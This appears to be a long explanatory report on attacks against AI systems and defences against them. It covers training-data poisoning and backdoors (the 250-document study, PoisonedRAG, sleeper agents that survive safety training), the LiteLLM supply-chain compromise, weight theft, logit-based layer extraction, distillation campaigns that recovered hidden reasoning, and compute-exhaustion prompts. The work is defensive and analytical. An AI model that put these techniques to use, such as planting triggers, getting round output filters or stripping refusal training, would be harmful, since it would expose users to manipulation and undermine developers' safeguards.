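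Output checks act after the model has produced the text. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted work blocked some of the answers in both book studies, but Ahmed and colleagues got around it by changing the settings and wording of their requests. Such a filter also needs a record of what it protects, which attackers can try to steal. Its refusals can reveal private data too. If an attacker submits guesses at Carla's address and the filter blocks only one, he has found the address. Output checks are still useful against accidental leaks, where nobody is trying to get past them.

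None of these methods protects data from the people who run the computers. Companies usually encrypt data on disk and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt it to work with it, and an administrator at the provider could read it then. Confidential computing removes most of this risk by using special hardware that keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, which the operating system and its administrators can't access. The company's software can use attestation to check that the right program is running there before it sends Ana's question. The company still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found flaws in several generations of this hardware.

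Protected hardware does not stop the other leaks, because it runs the model unchanged. The model can still repeat a memorised address in an answer, and an eavesdropper can still guess at the subject from the size of the encrypted pieces. Homomorphic encryption would let a provider compute on data without decrypting it, so users would not need to trust the hardware, but it remains far too slow for large language models.

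## Poisoned training data and tampered components

Data poisoning means planting material in training or reference data to change what an AI system does. Attackers can also tamper with the finished components a company downloads, such as model weights and software packages. In both cases, the attacker acts before the user asks the system a question.

### Where an attacker can get in

| What the attacker changes | How he can reach it | How the owner can repair the damage |
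|---|---|---|
| Web pages used for pre-training | He publishes pages, edits public ones or buys lapsed web addresses | Train the model again without them, at great expense |
| Fine-tuning examples | He works for a contractor who writes them, or breaks into its systems | Fine-tune the original model again |
| Human feedback | He submits dishonest ratings of the model's answers | Repeat the training without his ratings |
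| Retrieved documents | He sends an email or edits a shared file | Delete the document |
| An agent's stored memory | He gets the agent to save a false note | Restore a backup from before the attack |
| Downloaded weights | He uploads an altered copy of a popular model | Replace the file |
| Software packages | He takes over a project that publishes them | Replace the package and change every password it could reach |

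A company that builds on someone else's model takes over any damage in that model, even if its own data is clean.

### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

Poisoning can make a model worse at everything, for example by filling its training data with nonsense, but the model's owner will probably notice. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, treats a sudden, dramatic drop in performance as a likely sign of an attack. A slow decline more likely means that the world has changed since training.

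A targeted error affects only one subject. In a 2023 experiment, about 100 planted fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. If one of those phrases were a supplier's name, Ben's assistant might describe that supplier unfavourably in every comparison, and he would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. Researchers have used rare words, sentence structures, punctuation, writing styles and references to events after a certain date as triggers. A trigger could also be a way of writing typical of one group of people, so that the model treats that group differently. The NSA's advice to watch for sudden drops in performance does not help here, because it stays normal until someone uses the trigger.

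### Getting into web data

Developers often work from datasets that other people have assembled, and the NSA describes two cheap ways to poison them.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the curator made the list. If an address has lapsed by then, anyone can buy it and put up a different picture. This is called split-view poisoning because the curator and the developer see different content at the same address. The NSA estimates that an attacker can often buy control of enough addresses for an effective attack for about $1,000, and that for one dataset it cost $60.

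Frontrunning poisoning targets sites that publish copies of themselves on a schedule, as Wikipedia does twice a month. An attacker can make a false edit shortly before the copy is made, and the copy will keep the error even if an editor corrects the live page an hour later. One analysis estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset.

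Most training text for language models comes from web crawls, in which software collects whatever pages it finds. No curator has seen the original pages, so there is nothing to compare a changed page with.

### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers usually described poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. One earlier study, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data. If attackers needed to control a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption by planting the same number of documents in the training data of models of very different sizes. The study, by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest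 poisoning experiment up to that time.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, roughly the most efficient amount for a given computing budget. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the keyword, then several hundred random tokens.

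The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

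A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the next token was as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the keyword at the end. They counted an attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed on every model. With 250, it succeeded at all four model sizes. Anthropic's charts show that by the end of training, the keyword raised perplexity by about 240 for the smallest model and more than 400 for the others. With 500 documents, all four models learned the backdoor at nearly the same stage of training and ended up with similar scores.

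Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed to fill 0.1% of the training data.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035%, or 1 token in 28,600 | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
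| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016%, or 1 token in 619,000 | about 155,000 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and still learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents. The clean text probably does little to weaken the backdoor because it rarely contains the keyword. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which helps the attacker.

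Souly and colleagues ran two further sets of experiments to check whether the result depended on the setup. In one, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the model needed to see more in total, perhaps because it learns a backdoor over several separate updates.

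The other set of experiments matters more to a company that fine-tunes models. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor worked about as well whether the training set contained 1,000 or 100,000 harmless examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. If a contractor slips bad examples into the company's fine-tuning set, adding more good ones may not prevent a backdoor.

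### What the study leaves open

Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to poison a leading commercial model. NIST's taxonomy cites a training set of 11 trillion tokens for one very large model. In a set that size, 250 documents would make up about one token in 26 million. The trend might continue at that scale, but the experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens.

The behaviour was also simple. Gibberish is easy to teach and does limited harm, although it could make a model useless for anyone who retrieves a web page containing the keyword. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant more harmful backdoors, such as those that get around safety training. More complex behaviours might require more poisoned documents.

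A commercial model also goes through much more training before customers use it. The pre-training backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested did not survive further fine-tuning. An earlier study found that gibberish backdoors did survive it, while backdoors against safety training mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models, but they had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, after pre-training. It is therefore unclear how long a backdoor from the web would last in a real product.

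The attacker also has to get documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the harder part, since an attacker guaranteed one page in the dataset could simply make that page longer. But the Wikipedia estimate suggests that attackers can get this access. An attacker who could alter 0.27% of a dataset would control about 1,700 times the share that the 250 documents made up in the largest model's training data.

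### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually check a model on standard collections of questions. Souly and colleagues compared the original Pythia model with a version containing the language-switching backdoor on eight of them, including these four:

| Test | Original model | Model with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 23.0% | 22.0% |
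| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The largest difference on any of the eight was one percentage point, and small differences in that range mean little. The questions did not contain the trigger, so they measured only how the model behaves without it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to keep that behavior unchanged.

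Testers cannot try every possible trigger either. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Trying a million of them per second would take about four years, and the trigger might not be a phrase.

An imprecise backdoor is easier to find because phrases that resemble the trigger also activate it. This happened to some extent in the Pythia model right after poisoning, but it soon stopped when training continued on clean text. An attacker who poisons data early in training therefore gets a more precise backdoor, which is harder to detect.

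### False documents in a search index

An attacker does not need to affect training if he can write to the documents that an assistant searches. Suppose the attacker adds a page to a company's document store that gives a false address for submitting changes to bank details. When a user asks how to change her bank details, the assistant finds the page and gives her the false address as company policy. The page contains no instructions to the model, so a prompt injection detector is unlikely to flag it.

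Zou, Geng and colleagues measured this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They chose a set of questions and a wrong answer for each, then added five short texts per question to databases of millions of passages. One part of each text made the search program rank it highly, and another part supported the wrong answer. The model gave the attacker's answer to about 90% of the questions.

The size of the database offered almost no protection, because the model reads only the few passages that best match the question. In the standard setup the search returned five passages, and the attacker had supplied five that matched better than the genuine ones. Fetching more passages weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attacker had to know roughly what people would ask, but questions about pay and bank details are easy to guess.

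The company's best protection is to control who can add documents. If the assistant searches official policies and incoming email in the same index, it can retrieve a stranger's message instead of the policy handbook. Separate indexes would prevent this, as would a rule limiting answers about payments to documents from the personnel department.

An agent's memory needs similar care. It works like a small index that the agent writes itself, and a false note saved from an email can remain after the email is gone.

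### The compromise of LiteLLM

Most companies do not train their own models, but nearly all install software that other people wrote. LiteLLM is an open-source program that passes requests from a company's applications to models from different providers, so it often handles the access keys for all of those providers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) puts its downloads at about 23 million a week.

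In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM (2026) traced that attack to a security scanner that had itself been tampered with. The project then tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes: releases went through a private repository, the project signed its software images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. Attackers still got a malicious version out in October:

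1. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but did not revoke the key.
2. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and took an access token that gave control over all of the project's code repositories.
3. On 21 October, the attacker changed the release process so that it drew on a repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen.
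4. The process built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with malware inside.
5. On every computer that installed it, the malware ran whenever the programming language Python started, even if the program in use had nothing to do with LiteLLM. It collected passwords and access keys, including those for AI services.

The first two steps come from the project's final analysis, as reported by Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. LiteLLM had initially suspected a different entry point. In its early account, it also said it had widened publishing rights that same week so that two engineers could release daily fixes.

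The package was available for 104 minutes. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so fewer organisations may have been affected. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was using stolen Amazon cloud logins to check which AI models those accounts could run. Criminals do this to use expensive models at someone else's expense. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

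This was an ordinary software attack, but it affected AI systems in particular because the malware looked for the keys and settings of AI tools. In another attack, in May 2026, attackers placed malware in more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the one that the French developer Mistral provides for using its models. LiteLLM (2026) was not affected because it does not use Mistral's package.

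### What a signature proves

A digital signature starts with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file is exactly the one the secret key's holder signed.

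A signature check detects only changes made after signing. In October, LiteLLM's release process signed the malware like any other release, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. Likewise, a developer can unknowingly sign model weights that contain a backdoor, and the signature will still prove that the weights came from that developer.

In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key. Its signatures now rely on the identity of the release process, so there is no long-lived key to steal. This change alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled the release process.

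A provenance record shows where a file came from and how it was made. Help Net Security reports that the build record for LiteLLM's software image named the lookalike repository as its source. The record was public, but only customers who knew the correct repository name and checked the record against it would have had reason to reject the image.

Two simpler habits would also have protected the company. If it had specified the exact version and hash of every package, its software would have kept using the old copy of LiteLLM when the new one appeared. If it had waited a week before installing any new release, it would have avoided both the March and the October versions. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the company would need a way to make exceptions.

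### Checking data before training

The NSA advises organisations to record the origin of their data and every change to it in a signed ledger that only allows additions. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version, and the software should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails. These measures work well against someone who alters the data after the organisation has received it.

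Hashes also stop split-view poisoning if the curator publishes one for every picture on the list. The developer's software computes the hash of each downloaded picture and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. This also discards pictures that someone has harmlessly resized, so the dataset shrinks over time. Frontrunning gets past this check because the false edit is already in the copy when the publisher computes its hash. The NSA suggests that sites counter frontrunning by copying their pages in random order or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them.

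Crawled pages have no trusted original to compare against, so developers have to judge the content itself. For example, the NSA suggests trusting an image's caption only if the same image and caption appear together on many different websites. It calls filtering at this scale a best-effort task and does not prescribe a method.

Filtering out most poisoned documents may not stop an attack that needs only 250. If a filter catches 90% of them, the attacker has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. If it catches 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000, which is still far fewer than 0.1% of a large dataset. Pages full of random tokens should be easy to catch, but a page of plausible false statements looks much like an ordinary one. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 method that taught a model a response to a secret prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data.

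Voting can limit the damage without detecting anything. Suppose the company trains 101 small spam filters, each on a separate portion of its emails, and follows the majority. One planted email can affect only the filter that trained on it. If $n_A$ filters vote for the winning label and $n_B$ for the other, then $k$ planted emails cannot change the result as long as

$$n_A - n_B > 2k$$

If the vote is 80 to 21, an attacker would need at least 30 planted emails to change the result. The NSA recommends combining several models in this way, though without this guarantee. The method suits small classifiers but not large language models, because withstanding 250 planted documents would take a lead of more than 500 models, and nobody can afford to train that many.

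### Safe formats, trigger searches and retraining

Some older formats for model files can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of their layout. The security company Trail of Bits audited it in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. Using safetensors almost eliminates the risk that opening a model file will run an attacker's code, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

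Several methods look for a trigger in the finished model or in its input. Software can flag unusual words in a request, but it raises many false alarms because real requests often contain unusual words, such as names and product codes. Other methods search for inputs that produce suspicious behaviour, or train a classifier to tell models with backdoors from clean ones. A search that finds no trigger doesn't prove that the model is clean, because the search may have been too narrow. Souly and colleagues describe defence against backdoors in language models as unsolved.

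Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors, but slowly. In one Pythia experiment, the researchers inserted five poisoned batches shortly before the end of a run of 143,000 batches. The trigger's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further reduction took much more training than the last. The trigger still worked some of the time at the end.

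The timing of clean data seems to matter more than the amount. The NSA recommends adding enough clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues, who published five months after the NSA, found that mixing extra clean text in with the poison made little difference, but that clean training after the poison did help. A company that suspects its fine-tuning set is poisoned should therefore not rely on making the set bigger.

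The most reliable remedy is to restore a version of the model from before the poisoning and retrain it without the bad documents. Redoing the company's own fine-tuning may take a few hours, provided it has kept the original weights and knows which documents to leave out. Only the developer can redo pre-training, so the NSA advises customers to ask developers for a certificate that their training data contained no known compromised material, but this cannot cover poison that nobody has found.

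## Theft and copying of the model

Some attackers want the model itself. They can steal its weights, or send it enough questions to train an imitation on its answers. Both attacks breach confidentiality, though the service may keep running normally.

### What a thief gains from the weights

The provider of a hosted model can cap each customer's requests, screen them for signs of misuse and close accounts. None of these controls affects a stolen copy on the thief's own machines. The thief still needs expensive chips to run a large model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

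The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, since a short round of fine-tuning on examples of compliance can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

Stolen weights also make it easier to attack the original model. With a stolen copy of the model behind the company's assistant, the stranger could refine his email to Ana in private before sending it. He could also search the copy for private text it had memorised.

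A developer can cancel a stolen password, but cannot take back weights that somebody has copied.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, set out the usual scale for weight security. Each of its five levels is defined by the attacker it should stop. The attackers' budgets are rough upper limits for a single operation.

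| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what that attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

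The report identifies 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

SL5 offers less certainty than the lower levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to set concrete requirements for the level, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

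### What developers say about their own level

Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said they included more than 100 security controls and were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. They sound like RAND's SL3, except that SL3 covers insiders, and Anthropic had just excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its standard must stop.

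Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, starting at SL2. These levels are targets, so customers can't use them to determine what security Google has achieved.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability and needed stronger safeguards before release. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tighter access controls among the measures. This list is not enough to determine OpenAI's level on RAND's scale, because a state agency might get past all of the measures.

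The companies made all of these statements themselves, and none came with a published outside test of the level reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI about data centres and model weights, the speaker could give only a personal estimate because the facts are not public.

### Protecting the weights

Keeping fewer copies of a model's weights gives attackers fewer targets. According to the same talk, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, but will probably confine them to data centres. Staff can then use the model through a narrow interface that accepts prompts and returns answers but has no command for reading the weights.

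**Hardware isolation.** The protected hardware used in confidential computing can hide a developer's weights from a cloud company's staff, just as it can hide Ana's questions from the provider's administrators.

Under two-person approval, a second employee must approve any export of weights and any change to the software that handles them. A thief with one stolen login then cannot export the weights, but two colluding employees could, as could one employee whose colleague approves requests without reading them.

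To reduce the risk of insider theft, developers limit the number of people with access to the model, check their backgrounds, log what they do and withdraw access when they change jobs. These controls slow research down. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for standards designed around productivity, because researchers who find a secure system unbearable will look for ways around it.

**Limits on outgoing traffic.** Large models are slow to move, and a developer can exploit this. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and a thief has an unrestricted connection of 100 megabits a second:

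$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{8}\ \text{bits per second}} = 80{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 22\ \text{hours}$$

The thief could start on Saturday morning and finish before anyone came to work on Monday. If outgoing traffic is limited to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days. The thief can shorten this by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller and the model slightly worse, or by using several sites at once.

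| Situation | Time to remove the weights |
|---|---|
| No cap, 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| Cap of 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days |
| Same cap, weights compressed to a quarter | 25 days |
| Same cap at each of ten sites, not compressed | 10 days |
| Same cap at each of ten sites, compressed to a quarter | 2.5 days |

The cap therefore has to cover all sites together. It only slows the theft, which doesn't help if nobody investigates a steady 10 gigabytes a day going to an unfamiliar address. It also does nothing against an employee who carries the model out on a disk.

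A cap on outgoing data is easier to set for a research cluster than for a public service. At about four bytes a token, 10 gigabytes is 2.5 billion tokens, more than a research group is likely to send out in a day. A popular chatbot may send more, so its provider has to separate answers from other traffic, cap the other traffic tightly, and watch for weights disguised as answers.

None of this protects the know-how behind the model. In a later report, RAND notes that techniques and design knowledge are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them much harder to contain than a file of weights.

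### Recovering one layer from the scores

An attacker can also learn about the weights from the model's outputs. Some services show developers the model's highest logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used these scores to recover the last layer of commercial models.

The last layer multiplies the hidden state $h$, a vector of perhaps 2,048 numbers, by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

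$$s = Wh$$

There may be 50,000 scores in $s$, but they all depend on the same 2,048 numbers, so they cannot vary freely. In a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state, which the attacker cannot see | Scores, which the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
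| Third | (3, 2) | 3, 2, 5, 4 |

The third list of scores is three times the first plus twice the second. Every later list will also be a mixture of the first two, so the attacker learns that the hidden state has two numbers. The attacker can also recover $W$ from the lists, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20, confirming that their hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. The attack also revealed the hidden state size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though extracting that model's whole last layer would have cost more, at an estimated price of under $2,000. The attack did not recover any earlier layers, so its results were not enough to run the models.

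The services showed only a few scores per answer. The researchers got the rest by combining the scores with a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more likely. After they reported this, OpenAI blocked the combination and Google also changed its service. Developers who had combined the features for honest purposes lost that option.

### Training a rival on the answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI object when a competitor secretly distills their models in violation of their terms of service.

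The competitor trains the student to produce answers similar to the teacher's without access to the teacher's weights, usually by fine-tuning a model it has already pre-trained. The most valuable training material is the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate text it produces before its final answer, because this text includes steps that the answer leaves out. The student may not learn the teacher's refusals, since the competitor chooses which answers to train on.

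In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, Anthropic accused seven laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports the figures from the September accusation.

| Laboratory | When Anthropic reported it | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
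|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | September | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

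If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's would total about 300 billion tokens, more than the 260 billion on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model. DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would total only 0.3 billion, too little to pre-train a model but a large amount for fine-tuning.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept them as training data. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about this. Some of the requests contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies. If the company's assistant had run on such a service, Ben's questions about pay would have reached a company he had never heard of.

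OpenAI described a smaller campaign that targeted only its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's software encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. The operators copied an encrypted block into another conversation and asked the model there to write it out. The service decrypted the block for them, so they did not have to break the encryption. On 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests matching this pattern from more than 4,000 users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate.

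This weakness has better independent support than most claims about distillation. In August, outside researchers showed that they could recover reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by giving a strong model's encrypted block to a weaker model from the same company. OpenAI confirmed their findings, and the attacks stopped working after the researchers alerted the companies.

Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* says that Google also reported attempts to copy Gemini, including one in which the operators queried it up to 100,000 times. Google named no company. According to Mediafax's *Companii americane acuză firme chineze că au copiat modele AI*, Google believes such attacks do not affect ordinary users and mainly violate its intellectual property.

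### How the companies traced the campaigns

Because a single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, Anthropic searched for tens of thousands of near-identical requests that came from hundreds of accounts and all targeted the same skill. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. The Alibaba accounts all used one fixed instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

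Anthropic used other evidence to link the accounts to particular companies. It matched information attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

US government agencies have made similar accusations. Exame reports that an alert from the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA on 8 September 2026 named six Chinese companies. The alert makes the accusations more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own information.

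### What outsiders dispute

Outsiders cannot check the attributions, because the companies have not published the underlying records. OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

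Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The exchange counts cannot establish this because they measure how much text the operators collected. Showing how much the student models gained from that text would require training the same models without it. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on advanced chips, so it has an interest in making this claim, though the claim may still be true.

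Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) compares Anthropic's complaint with its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as does Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The criticism is fair about ownership, but it does not address the concern that a copied model may have the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards.

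### Rate limits and account checks

A limit on requests per account is easy to impose, but attackers can get around it by using more accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came to about 670 per account over the whole campaign, which a busy programmer could exceed in a few weeks. Alibaba's accounts were easier to spot, with up to about 860 exchanges each per day. A limit strict enough to stop the campaign reported in February would also block many honest customers who run agents.

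Stricter identity checks make each account more expensive to open. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators most often abused those routes. Some independent model testers use the same routes, and a student or a researcher without an institution may find it hard to prove who they are.

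Neither measure helps if a laboratory buys conversations from someone with a legitimate account. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route much harder to stop than direct attacks.

### Hidden reasoning and classifiers

Developers now show users a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, and use classifiers to block attempts to extract the rest. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own tests with automated attackers, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

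It is less clear how much hiding a model's reasoning protects its skills. OpenAI trained one student model on a teacher's exact reasoning and another on the answers and summaries users normally see. The first student usually did better after fine-tuning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training, the first student stayed ahead with the largest computing budget tested but fell behind with smaller ones. A competitor can therefore learn a lot from ordinary answers and summaries.

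When providers hide a model's reasoning to prevent copying, honest users lose a means of supervision. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If instructions in an email steered Ben's assistant, for example, its reasoning might mention them before it acted. Ben can still inspect the log of tool calls, but by then the assistant may have already sent a message. O'Shei concedes that reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what a model is doing.

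Anthropic estimates that its new defences cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. That figure can include only the copying Anthropic detects, so it would be too high if some operators had found a quieter method. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its safeguards below 0.1%. If that applies to each request, a customer whose agents send 5,000 requests a day could lose up to five of them. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic bills persistent abusers for blocked queries, which would be especially frustrating for a customer flagged by mistake. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

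### Watermarks

A watermark may help prove that a model was copied, though it does not prevent copying. As the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves and favours one of them, too slightly for readers to notice. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that another model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. They could detect it with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

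Someone with the key then counts favoured tokens in the student's output. An unrelated model would pick them about 50% of the time. If a suspected student picks them 53% of the time in 1,000 tokens, the excess is about 1.9 standard deviations, which could be luck. At the same rate over 100,000 tokens, the excess is about 19 standard deviations, which is too large to be luck.

Watermarks barely affect honest users, who can still see the model's reasoning and don't have to verify their identity. But a competitor can weaken the watermark by rewording the answers before training on them. Watermarks also work poorly in code, because they rely on influencing the choice between tokens, and often only one token is correct. Coding was one of the main skills the operators wanted from Claude.

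## Staying in service under attack

An attacker can make an AI system useless without breaking into it. The oldest method is flooding the service with requests, but AI systems are also vulnerable because the amount of work they do depends on the content of the text they read. One email can keep a company's assistant busy for an hour or make it refuse to answer. Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as an attack on availability as well as on integrity and privacy.

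### Inputs that cost too much

Every token takes computation, so a long answer costs the provider more than a short one. A difficult puzzle makes a reasoning model produce more text before it answers. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), short prompts made ten models produce 17,000 to 19,000 tokens on average, 6.3 to 6.9 times as many as ordinary questions did. Problems from a mathematics competition drew about 12,300 tokens of reasoning, so the attack does not require much ingenuity.

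The attacker can also be an outsider. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that places a decoy problem in material the model retrieves. The model works on the decoy and still answers the user's question correctly, so the user notices only a delay.

Limiting the length of each answer caps this kind of damage for a single call, but an agent calls its model many times for one task. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool that leads an agent through a long chain of calls and still lets it finish the job. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) counts such an attack as successful even when the task is completed, because the extra cost is the harm.

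### Paying repeatedly for the same text

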